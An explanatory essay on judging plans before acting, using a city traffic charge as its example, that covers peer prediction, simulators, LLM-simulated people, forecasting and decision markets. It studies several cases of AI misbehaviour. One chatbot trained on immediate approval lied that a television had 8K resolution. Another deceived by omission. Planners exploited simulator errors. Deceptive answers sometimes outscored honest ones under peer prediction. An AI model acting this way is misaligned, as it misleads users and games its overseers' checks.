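Peer prediction compares several people or models with one another, rather than comparing one system's own answers. Qiu and colleagues introduced it with a puzzle at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, whereas someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. A judge who knows no geometry could therefore pick out the expert by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

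This simple version is easy to cheat. Someone who answers 17 and predicts that everyone else will say 3 also looks like an expert. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore leave the predictions to a separate language model. It estimates how likely Bob's answer is, reads Alice's answer, and estimates again. Alice's score is:

log(probability of Bob's answer after reading Alice's) − log(probability before)

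She scores log 2, or about 0.69, if her answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if it lowers it to 10%. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate, nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. With a large and varied group, this holds approximately even when their beliefs differ.

In one experiment, a language model trained to give deceptive answers was retrained using these scores. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although the model that made the predictions was about 60 times smaller. But with four participants and a larger predicting model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four were deceptive. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

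Peer prediction can expose one person's consistent but false story, because the others' answers are evidence from outside that story. It doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If nobody in the group knows that the circle turns four times, people who say 3 will predict one another's answers perfectly. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and even the person who set it had the wrong answer.

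The council's consultants could likewise all rely on the same reports from Stockholm. The scoring also gives people little reason to share what only they know. A planner might have just heard that the bus depot will close. This news could ruin the case for the charge, but sharing it wouldn't raise the planner's score, because it doesn't help predict what the other consultants will say.

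## Can a simulated world stand in for a playout?

A chess playout follows the actual rules of chess, so every position it reaches could arise in a real game, and it can mislead only through the moves the program chose. A simulation of the council's charge would also carry the plan forward step by step, but it needs a model of how drivers, buses and roads behave. That model can be wrong at every step, which limits how reliably the simulation can test the plan.

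### How small errors grow

Small errors in a simulator build up much faster when they always go the same way than when they are random. Suppose a traffic simulator predicts each month's traffic from its own prediction for the month before, and each step overstates traffic by a further 1%. Its figure will be 13% too high after a year (1.01¹² ≈ 1.13) and 43% too high after three years. If each 1% error is equally likely to go up or down, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error after three years is only about 6% (1% × √36).

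An error of 13% is more than half the size of the one-fifth cut in traffic that the council expects. But for choosing between plans, it matters more that the simulator's errors are the same for every plan than that they are small. Say 50,000 cars a day would enter without the charge and 40,000 with it. If the simulator overstates both figures by 13%, it gives 56,500 and 45,200, and the cut is still a fifth. If it overstates only the first, the cut appears to be 29%.

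*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) examines simulators that learn from data to predict what follows from each action. It found that they produced impossible events most often in situations with little data. In a simulation of the video game Pong, for example, the ball could jump back into play after a player had scored. Some simulations also looked plausible but ignored the action. A traffic simulator with this fault could show a believable city that looked the same with or without the charge.

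### Judging advice after a simulated outcome

Even a flawed simulator may be useful for judging advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with training on approval. People who rate advice right after reading it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences their guess. The value they expect then is the foresight value. The paper proposes using the hindsight value instead, which is the value expected by a simulator that hasn't seen the advice.

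Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A user asks a chatbot for advice and then makes a choice.
2. A simulator generates what happens after that choice. Its instructions leave out the conversation, so the chatbot's wording can't affect the outcome.
3. An evaluator sees the outcome and compares the advice with another chatbot's.
4. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely.

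Suppose, for example, that a charge would really cut traffic by 10%. A sober report leads readers to expect 10%, and a glowing one leads them to expect 30%. Readers who rate the reports right away will probably prefer the glowing one. A simulator given neither report might predict a cut of 15%. That prediction is wrong, but the error is the same for both reports, so the glowing one gains nothing by overselling. If the simulator had been given the reports, the glowing one might have raised the simulated cut too, and overselling would again be rewarded.

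The simulation also has to run long enough to reach the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues put a limit on what it misses by stopping after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, the measured difference between two ways of advising differs from the full difference by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

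With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 10. Stopping after 10 steps can leave an error of up to 3.1, and stopping after 30 steps an error of up to 0.38. These limits don't include errors in the simulator, which have more time to grow in a longer run.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list of features, but the user had to ask about them. A user who chose nothing got a utility of 0, and one who chose an option without the required feature got −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price of the chosen one.

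In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it for $1,860, and option C has it for $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the chatbot has no information about its resolution. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

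During training on immediate ratings, approval rose while utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on the shopping task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Approval | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the larger model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
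| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers who bought nothing would have done better than those who followed the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised approval but lowered utility, while training on hindsight ratings raised utility.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots based on another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after making their choice, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

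| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so no one could have used them to tell which chatbot gave better advice. After learning the outcome, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings more than a point lower.

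These are small models and simple choices. Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than simulating a city, and the customer can check the resolution soon after buying the television. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of simulation may be too simple for plans with many stages.

Hindsight also failed to prevent deception by omission. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. As far as the customer knew, the outcome was satisfactory, because nothing revealed the cheaper model. A consultant could similarly present a charge that works and leave out a bus lane that would have worked as well for less money.

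### When the author supplies the simulator

The hindsight method worked almost as well when the chatbot's own model served as the simulator. In that experiment, the simulator was used to remove the reward for overselling, which doesn't require more knowledge than the chatbot already has. A council that wants to find out whether a plan will work needs a simulator that adds knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a consultant can safely supply the simulation along with the plan.

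Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether a model's own simulations can stand in for playouts. They used a text game in which the player must find household objects, clean or heat them, and put them somewhere. A planning program can work out the shortest solution, so every choice has a correct grade. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model rated four actions, one of which was impossible in the current situation. Chen and Chen varied only the note that accompanied each action.

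| Note with each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% correct | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Qwen-27B's simulation | 72.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True outcomes improved the choices of all three models, so they could use correct notes. Their own simulations made almost no difference. Qwen's simulations helped the weaker Llama, which knew less about which actions were possible, but didn't help Gemma, which knew about as much as Qwen.

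In one of Llama's mistakes, the player is standing at a rubbish bin that contains a CD, and the best action is to take the CD. Without notes, Llama rates this action highest, at 7.34 out of 9, and rates going to the bin, where the player already is, at 6.82. Llama's simulation of going to the bin describes the player arriving and finding the CD, which raises that action's rating to 7.47, above the correct action. In the game, going to the bin does nothing, and with that information the rating falls to 5.04. Overall, Llama's simulations described 86% of the impossible actions as successful.

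The two larger models made this mistake much less often, but their simulations mostly repeated what the models already took into account. Qwen's simulation correctly predicted failure 84% of the time when Qwen had already rated the impossible action lowest, and 62% of the time when it hadn't, which is when a warning would have been more useful.

Over whole games, a model's own simulations did help. Qwen completed 90.3% of the games with them and 81.3% without, although about two thirds of the objects it expected to find because of a simulation weren't there. It completed 87.3% with notes that only recalled what the player had seen earlier, so the simulations apparently worked largely as reminders during a long task. Gemma also did better with its own simulations, completing 76.9% instead of 70.9%, but it completed 77.6% when it took its first choice of action without rating any alternatives.

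A consultant may likewise improve a plan after simulating it, perhaps by remembering that the buses are full on Mondays. The simulation is still weak evidence for the council, because it is probably based on the same beliefs about drivers as the plan. Someone else's simulator is more useful if that person knows something the consultant doesn't.

### Plans that exploit the simulator's errors

A simulator can favour a bad plan even though the consultant's prose has no effect on its results. Suppose the consultant tries 500 combinations of price and boundary in a traffic simulator that leaves out parking on the streets just outside the boundary. The combination with the best simulated result may be the one that sends the most cars to those streets, since the simulator counts them as gone. This is the winner's curse again, but comparing more combinations also makes it more likely that one will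 score well because of what the simulator leaves out.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes a planner trained to make a robot arm pick up and move a cube. The planner improved its plans by running them through a simulator that had learned from recordings. When the researchers examined its failures, they found that the simulator sometimes predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm after a missed grasp. A plan could therefore succeed in the simulator without the arm touching the cube, and more searching would not have corrected the simulator's error.

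The researchers ran the planner's plans in the actual test environment, used the results to retrain the simulator, and then trained the planner again. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one simulator and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. An arm that did nothing would have scored 56%. The false grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling say the planner can still exploit errors, and they don't know when it will.

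Another approach is to detect suspicious simulations before a planner learns from them. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores each simulated sequence by how far it seems to depart from reality, and uses the score in training. This could reduce how often the planner exploits the simulator's errors, though the planner may still find errors that the score misses.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of such simulators, points out that one that looks realistic may still rank robot programs in the wrong order. It recommends comparing the simulated ranking with results from a real robot. The strictest test it describes is to let a program search for plans that succeed only because of the simulator's faults.

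The council can't compare rankings in this way, because it would have to introduce several charges in turn. But a reviewer could look for faults by checking where each missing car went under the winning combination, or by running that combination through a second simulator that another team built from different data. If its advantage disappears there, the first simulator may have overrated it. The second run won't help if both simulators leave out the same streets.

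### Simulators with a daily score

Unlike the council, weather forecasters can compare their simulators with reality every day. A hurricane forecast gives the storm's position and strength at set times, and within five days anyone can measure the errors. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that forecasters also compare each model with a simple benchmark, which assumes the storm will carry on as it is and behave like past storms. Even a complicated model has no skill if its forecasts are no more accurate than the benchmark's.

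In 2026, Google DeepMind's AI model was the most accurate publicly available guide to where storms would go. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's path were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the center's, but a method that combines several models and corrects their known errors predicted strength better than both.

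This kind of scoring also shows when a model is good at one thing and bad at another. In 2025, a European AI model predicted storms' paths well but predicted their strength worse than the simple benchmark did. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that, when tested on the 2025 storms, cut the error in strength to a third of what it had been.

Forecast errors still grow quickly with time. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At past rates of improvement, gaining that day would have taken about ten years. The model also works at a much coarser resolution than scientists had thought necessary, and nobody fully understands why it is so accurate. Forecasters can still rely on it because they have its scores, much as chess players rely on Stockfish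 without being able to explain all its moves.

Weather is easier to simulate than the effects of a traffic charge. Storms are all different, but they obey the same physics, and DeepMind's model learned from nearly 5,000 of them. Publishing a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. Forecasters also don't choose the storm's path, so they can't search for one that looks good only because of the model's errors.

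The council could build a daily record for its traffic simulator too, by predicting each day's queues the day before and then counting the cars. After a year it would know how well the simulator predicts ordinary traffic, but not how well it predicts the response to a charge, since drivers would not have faced one in that time.

### Simulated people

Some researchers try to fill this gap by asking language models to play the people a plan would affect. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The experiments had tested 469 effects, such as how reading a message changed people's opinions, on 119,330 participants. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier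 version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

The accuracy doesn't seem to come from remembering published results, because correlations stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. But the simulations systematically overstated the size of the effects. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though they still matched those of combined expert forecasts. A high correlation shows that the model tends to rank effects correctly. If it predicts effects of 10, 20 and 30 points where the real ones are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but a council that relies on the figures will expect five times the real effect.

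GPT-4 has also had trouble with effects that depend on circumstances. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes earlier replications in which it reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Its answers also often showed effects where people's had shown none. The effect of the council's charge depends on interactions, since the charge may get commuters onto buses only where there is a stop nearby.

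### Copies of particular people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving the model more information about each person helps. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, preferences and abilities. The real people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes.

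The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers came on each scale, was 74.8%, while random answers scored 62.9%. Twins built from only 14 basic facts, such as age and income, scored 74.6%, so the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing to accuracy. Those answers did raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20.

The twins also tended to be too alike, too rational and too close to stereotypes. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as inaccurate as asking ten people. For a question about public opinion, a councillor could easily ask ten people instead.

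### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation can describe people well and still be wrong about how a plan would change their behaviour. Suppose 30% of drivers would take the bus without a charge and 35% with one. A simulator that predicts 32% in both cases is off by at most three points, but it misses the five-point effect of the charge. Another that predicts 50% and 55% is off by 20 points each time but gets the effect right because its errors cancel, as they did when the traffic simulator overstated both figures by 13%.

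Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this difference matters in practice. They used language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour. The language models' errors in predicting individual answers were only about 7% larger than those of simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating the effects of the interventions were about twice as large, at around 9 percentage points compared with 4.

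Choosing the most realistic simulation could make the estimated effects less accurate. Giving the models examples of answers from similar people made individual answers more accurate, but increased the errors in the effects in eight of nine comparisons. In one of these, Claude 3 Haiku's error for climate-friendly behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The models also linked beliefs to behaviour too closely. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11, while among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini it was 0.39. A simulation of the council's residents would probably have the same problem, and so underestimate how many approve of buses but still drive. The study's three models were all small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

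### Tests on real behaviour

Two vaccination trials are a harder test, because researchers could check official records to see who had been vaccinated. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants of these trials, in Sweden and rural Ghana. When the models had no data from the trials, the vaccination rates they predicted were wrong by up to 75 percentage points.

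In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants researchers had set aside for the test. After training on other vaccination studies and surveys, four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points without this training, but the trial's results were public before the model was trained, so its training data may have included them.

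The researchers next trained the four models on a fifth of the data from each trial, as if it were a pilot study. The simulated vaccination rates then came close to the real ones, but the models had mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment's effect was only 1.6 points, and the models trained on that pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. In the Ghanaian pilot, a larger cash payment appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points among the other participants.

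The trials were so noisy that the errors of these models could not be distinguished from those of a forecast that the treatments would do nothing. The models were more useful for predicting which Swedes would get vaccinated, because the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. Combining these predictions with real data improved precision as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have. A simple statistical model based on four of the questions did almost as well.

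Newer language models have done better when researchers asked for the effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered for their experiments. The models predicted the size of the effects with small errors, and their stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. Vivalt used papers first shared in 2026, after the training data of models such as GPT-5.5 ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the results. This is good evidence that models contain useful information about interventions, but it doesn't show that simulating each person is the best way to extract it.

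### People respond to the policy

A plan can also change the patterns that a simulator has learned. Say 300 cars a day have parked just outside the future boundary for ten years. A simulator trained on those years will predict about 300 again. That prediction would have been right every day so far, but only because there was no charge. Once the charge begins, drivers have a new reason to park there, and the number may rise to 3,000. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976 about models used to compare economic policies.

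The simulator needs to represent why people park where they do to predict what they will do when the price changes. More data from the same ten years won't solve this problem. The simulator may also have to allow for several rounds of responses. For example, drivers might fill the streets outside the boundary, residents there might demand parking permits, and some of the drivers might then switch to the bus or go back to paying the charge.

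To test whether a simulator can do this, the council could give it data from a city just before a charge began and compare its predictions with what followed. The comparison would have to include where people parked and when they travelled, as well as how many cars crossed the boundary. The council would do better with a city whose results came out after the language model's training data ended, if it can find one. The results of Stockholm's 2006 trial, otherwise an obvious choice, are probably in that data.

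## Can forecasts of a plan's results do the engine's job?

The council can forecast the effects of its charge without simulating them. If it publishes the forecasts before the charge begins, anyone can later compare them with the results. But that check is possible only after the council has acted, whereas an engine evaluates a move before the player makes it. Forecasts could still help in advance if they came from someone whose earlier forecasts had proved accurate.

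### Turning a reason into predictions

The reason "drivers will switch to buses" includes no number of drivers or date, so almost any result could fit it. To test it, the council has to turn it into predictions, each with a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source for the figures, and give each prediction a probability.

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, because (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

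Suppose the council makes three predictions about the sixth month of the charge:

| Prediction | Council's forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 42,000 cars enter the centre on an average weekday | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Buses carry at least 6,000 more passengers a day than a year earlier | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| Journeys on the main roads take at least two minutes less | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |

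Journeys became shorter, but the council's stated reason looks wrong. Traffic fell without the expected rise in bus passengers, so perhaps drivers stayed at home or shopped outside the centre. If the council had forecast only journey times, it would have taken the result as support for its reason.

A prediction tests a reason best when people who reject the reason would give it a different probability. If the council's critics also expected traffic to fall, the traffic result can't settle their disagreement. But if they gave the rise in bus passengers a probability of 0.3, they score 0.09 on it while the council scores 0.64. Asking critics to choose some of the predictions also stops the council from setting itself only easy ones, such as a prediction that at least one bus route will gain passengers.

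The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f, the score they should expect is:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.16, while one who says 1 to sound confident expects 0.20. The second part of the formula depends only on the event and is largest when p is 0.5, so an average score also reflects how hard the questions were. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, anyone can score about 0.02 by forecasting a 2% chance of rain every day.

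### What a record says about one forecast

A skilled forecaster who says 0.8 should still be wrong one time in five, so a single result is weak evidence about the forecast. Suppose the charge really has a 60% chance of shortening journeys, and one adviser says 0.6 while another says 0.8. The second adviser will score better whenever journeys shorten, which is 60% of the time. The first does better by 0.04 per question on average, but luck typically shifts the gap by about 0.2 on any one question. The first adviser's expected lead reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after roughly 100 such questions.

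The council could ask 100 questions about its one charge, but the answers wouldn't be independent. If the buses run late all year, dozens of predictions will be wrong for the same reason. The council therefore has to judge its advisers by their forecasts on other subjects, and an adviser with a good overall average can still be weak on one subject. An adviser who averages 0.12 on 95 questions about the economy and 0.40 on five about transport has an overall average of 0.134.

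Good forecasting records in other fields seem to carry over badly to the progress of AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each have a million-dollar prize. AI then solved one. This proves little by itself, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem with the forecasts.

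### How good the best forecasters are

AI systems have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question on the platform's scale, where 0 means the teams did equally well. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the teams are equally good.

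| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

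On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) adds that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

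This makes good forecasts much cheaper. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The council can now ask an AI system about every version of its charge in an afternoon, which comes close to consulting an engine, at least in speed.

But the records come from questions that are settled quickly. Two typical examples that Metaculus gives from its spring contest are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell its shares to the public before 15 March. The contest opened in January, and its questions had answers by May. A forecast of how many cars will enter the centre six months from now is fairly similar. A forecast of where firms will open over the next ten years is very different, because even someone who made hundreds of them today would have to wait ten years for final scores.

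Short contests may also reward habits that are less useful for judging plans. Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a question about the next three months, but it may suit the council's charge less well, since the charge is meant to change the status quo and traffic may respond within days.

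### Only the chosen plan has a result

The council can't replay the year with the other choice, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the option the council rejected and still keep a perfect record.

This also affects what the forecasts mean. A conditional forecast, written P(success | plan), is the probability of an outcome given that we observe an event or decision. An interventional forecast, written P(success | do(plan)), is the probability of the outcome if someone deliberately takes the action, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it. Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Trials that assigned vitamin D at random suggest that taking it reduces the risk only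 a little, if at all.

The two kinds of forecast can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a government has a plan for supporting the economy and mostly uses it in a crisis:

| Situation | How often it occurs | How often the government adopts the plan | Success with the plan | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 50% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Calm | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The plan adds 0.10 to the chance of success in both situations. But nine in ten adoptions happen in a crisis, and nine in ten decisions not to adopt happen in calm periods. The conditional forecasts are therefore:

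- with the plan: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35
- without the plan: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65

The plan appears to lower the chance of success by 0.30. For the interventional forecasts, we set the plan's use ourselves, so crises make up half of the cases either way:

- with the plan: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55
- without the plan: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

The government needs the second pair to decide whether the plan is a good one, but the Brier score rewards the first. When the government adopts the plan, a forecast of 0.35 has an expected score of 0.2275, while a forecast of 0.55 has a worse expected score of 0.2675. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on adopted plans and still mislead a government that treated the forecasts as estimates of a plan's effects.

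One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for a crisis and for a calm period, and weight them by how common each situation is. Alexander describes experts who would extend this to many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person about but feasible with AI. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

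The forecaster has to include every circumstance that affects both the decision and the result, and some may be secret. The forecaster can also include too much. For example, the council shouldn't hold the number of bus passengers fixed when it forecasts the effect of the charge, because the charge is supposed to work by getting people onto buses.

### Betting on a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens, so a price of 60p suggests a chance of about 60%. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. A decision market has a separate market for each option, and all bets on the options that aren't chosen are cancelled and refunded. The council could run one market on journey times with the charge and another on journey times without it.

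If the council treats the prices only as advice, the prices can mislead it in the same way as the conditional forecasts in the example. Suppose traders think that the council will introduce the charge only if it is secretly short of money, and that it will then probably cut bus services too. They will expect poor results with the charge, even if the charge itself helps. Dynomight notes that Hanson warned in 2013 about decision makers who know things that traders don't.

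The council could promise to follow the prices, so that its secrets no longer affect the choice. Dynomight argues that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and gives an example with two coins. The coin with the higher price will be flipped, and a bet on it pays $1 if it lands heads. You are sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and you think there is a 59% chance that side is heads.

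A contract on coin A is worth 60 cents to you, but you can pay more for one on coin B if other traders may find out which way coin B lands. If it always lands tails, they will push its price down, the market won't flip it, and you'll get your money back. If it always lands heads, you'll win. You therefore bid more for coin B, even though you think it is slightly less likely to land heads.

A commenter on the post objects that this works only while your bids don't help to get coin B chosen, because once they do, you can't count on a refund. On this view, the prices of unlikely options may be wrong, but the best option can still have the highest price. In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that prices conditional on a random decision also avoid the problem. If a coin toss decided whether to adopt the government's plan in the example, crises would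 make up half of the cases both with and without the plan, and the success rates would be 0.55 and 0.45. Dynomight accepts that there are solutions but says that all have drawbacks.

A forecaster may also profit from steering the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes that A's figure should be 70% and that B's is right, and the market pays for making forecasts more accurate.

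If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because nobody sees how A would have done. But if the expert also lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager hires A. The expert can then expect to be paid for the better forecast of A, and nobody will check the false forecast of B. The manager gets a 70% chance of success instead of 80%.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an even more perverse example, in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance, but an expert knows that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in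 solar, and the expert can expect to be paid for predicting that solar would probably lose money.

The 2011 paper has a solution. The decision maker chooses partly at random, giving every option some chance, and divides each score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Correcting A's forecast from 60% to 70% improves its expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01. The expert's expected reward for this is:

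- if A is the likely choice: 0.95 × (0.01 / 0.95) = 0.01
- if A is the unlikely choice: 0.05 × (0.01 / 0.05) = 0.01

The chance of being chosen cancels out, so the expert gains nothing by changing who gets the job. Lowering B's forecast from 80% to 69% now reduces the expert's expected score by 0.11² = 0.0121, which is more than the expert can gain from A. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method can make honesty the single best strategy for every forecaster if some option has no chance of being chosen.

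To keep forecasts honest, the decision maker must sometimes choose, at random, an option that the forecasts rate as worse. In the hiring example, this lowers the chance of success by an average of half a percentage point (5% of ten points). A council would find this harder to accept, because it makes the decision only once and would have a 1 in 20 chance of having to go ahead with a plan that its own forecasters had advised against. Lowering that chance may require larger payments. If the worse option has a 5% chance, the council may have to multiply payments by 20, and if it has a 1% chance, by 100.

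Some arrangements don't require the council to choose at random, but they provide less information. The 2014 paper shows that a decision maker can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay the expert so that the best recommendation earns the most. The council would then have advice but no forecasts for each option. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on their predictions of something observable that is related to each option's results. For example, they could predict what drivers will say in a survey about each version of the charge. The council could score these predictions whatever it decided, but drivers might not do what they said in the survey.

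### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts affect their own outcome, and a forecast that the council will drop the charge might be one of them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that in some cases no correct forecast exists. Suppose a large wave of Covid-19 will come unless the government orders social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of a wave is above 50%. If the forecast is above 50%, the government orders distancing and the actual chance of a wave is zero. If the forecast is 50% or lower, there is no distancing and the wave is certain. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong.

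Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each response. For example, "a wave without distancing and no wave with it" stays correct after publication. This works in general only if the forecast influences the result solely through the response it names. The council's charge may not meet that condition. If drivers read that the charge will clear the roads, some may decide that driving in is worth £5, and the forecast itself would then bring cars back. The forecaster would therefore also have to specify what drivers have been told.

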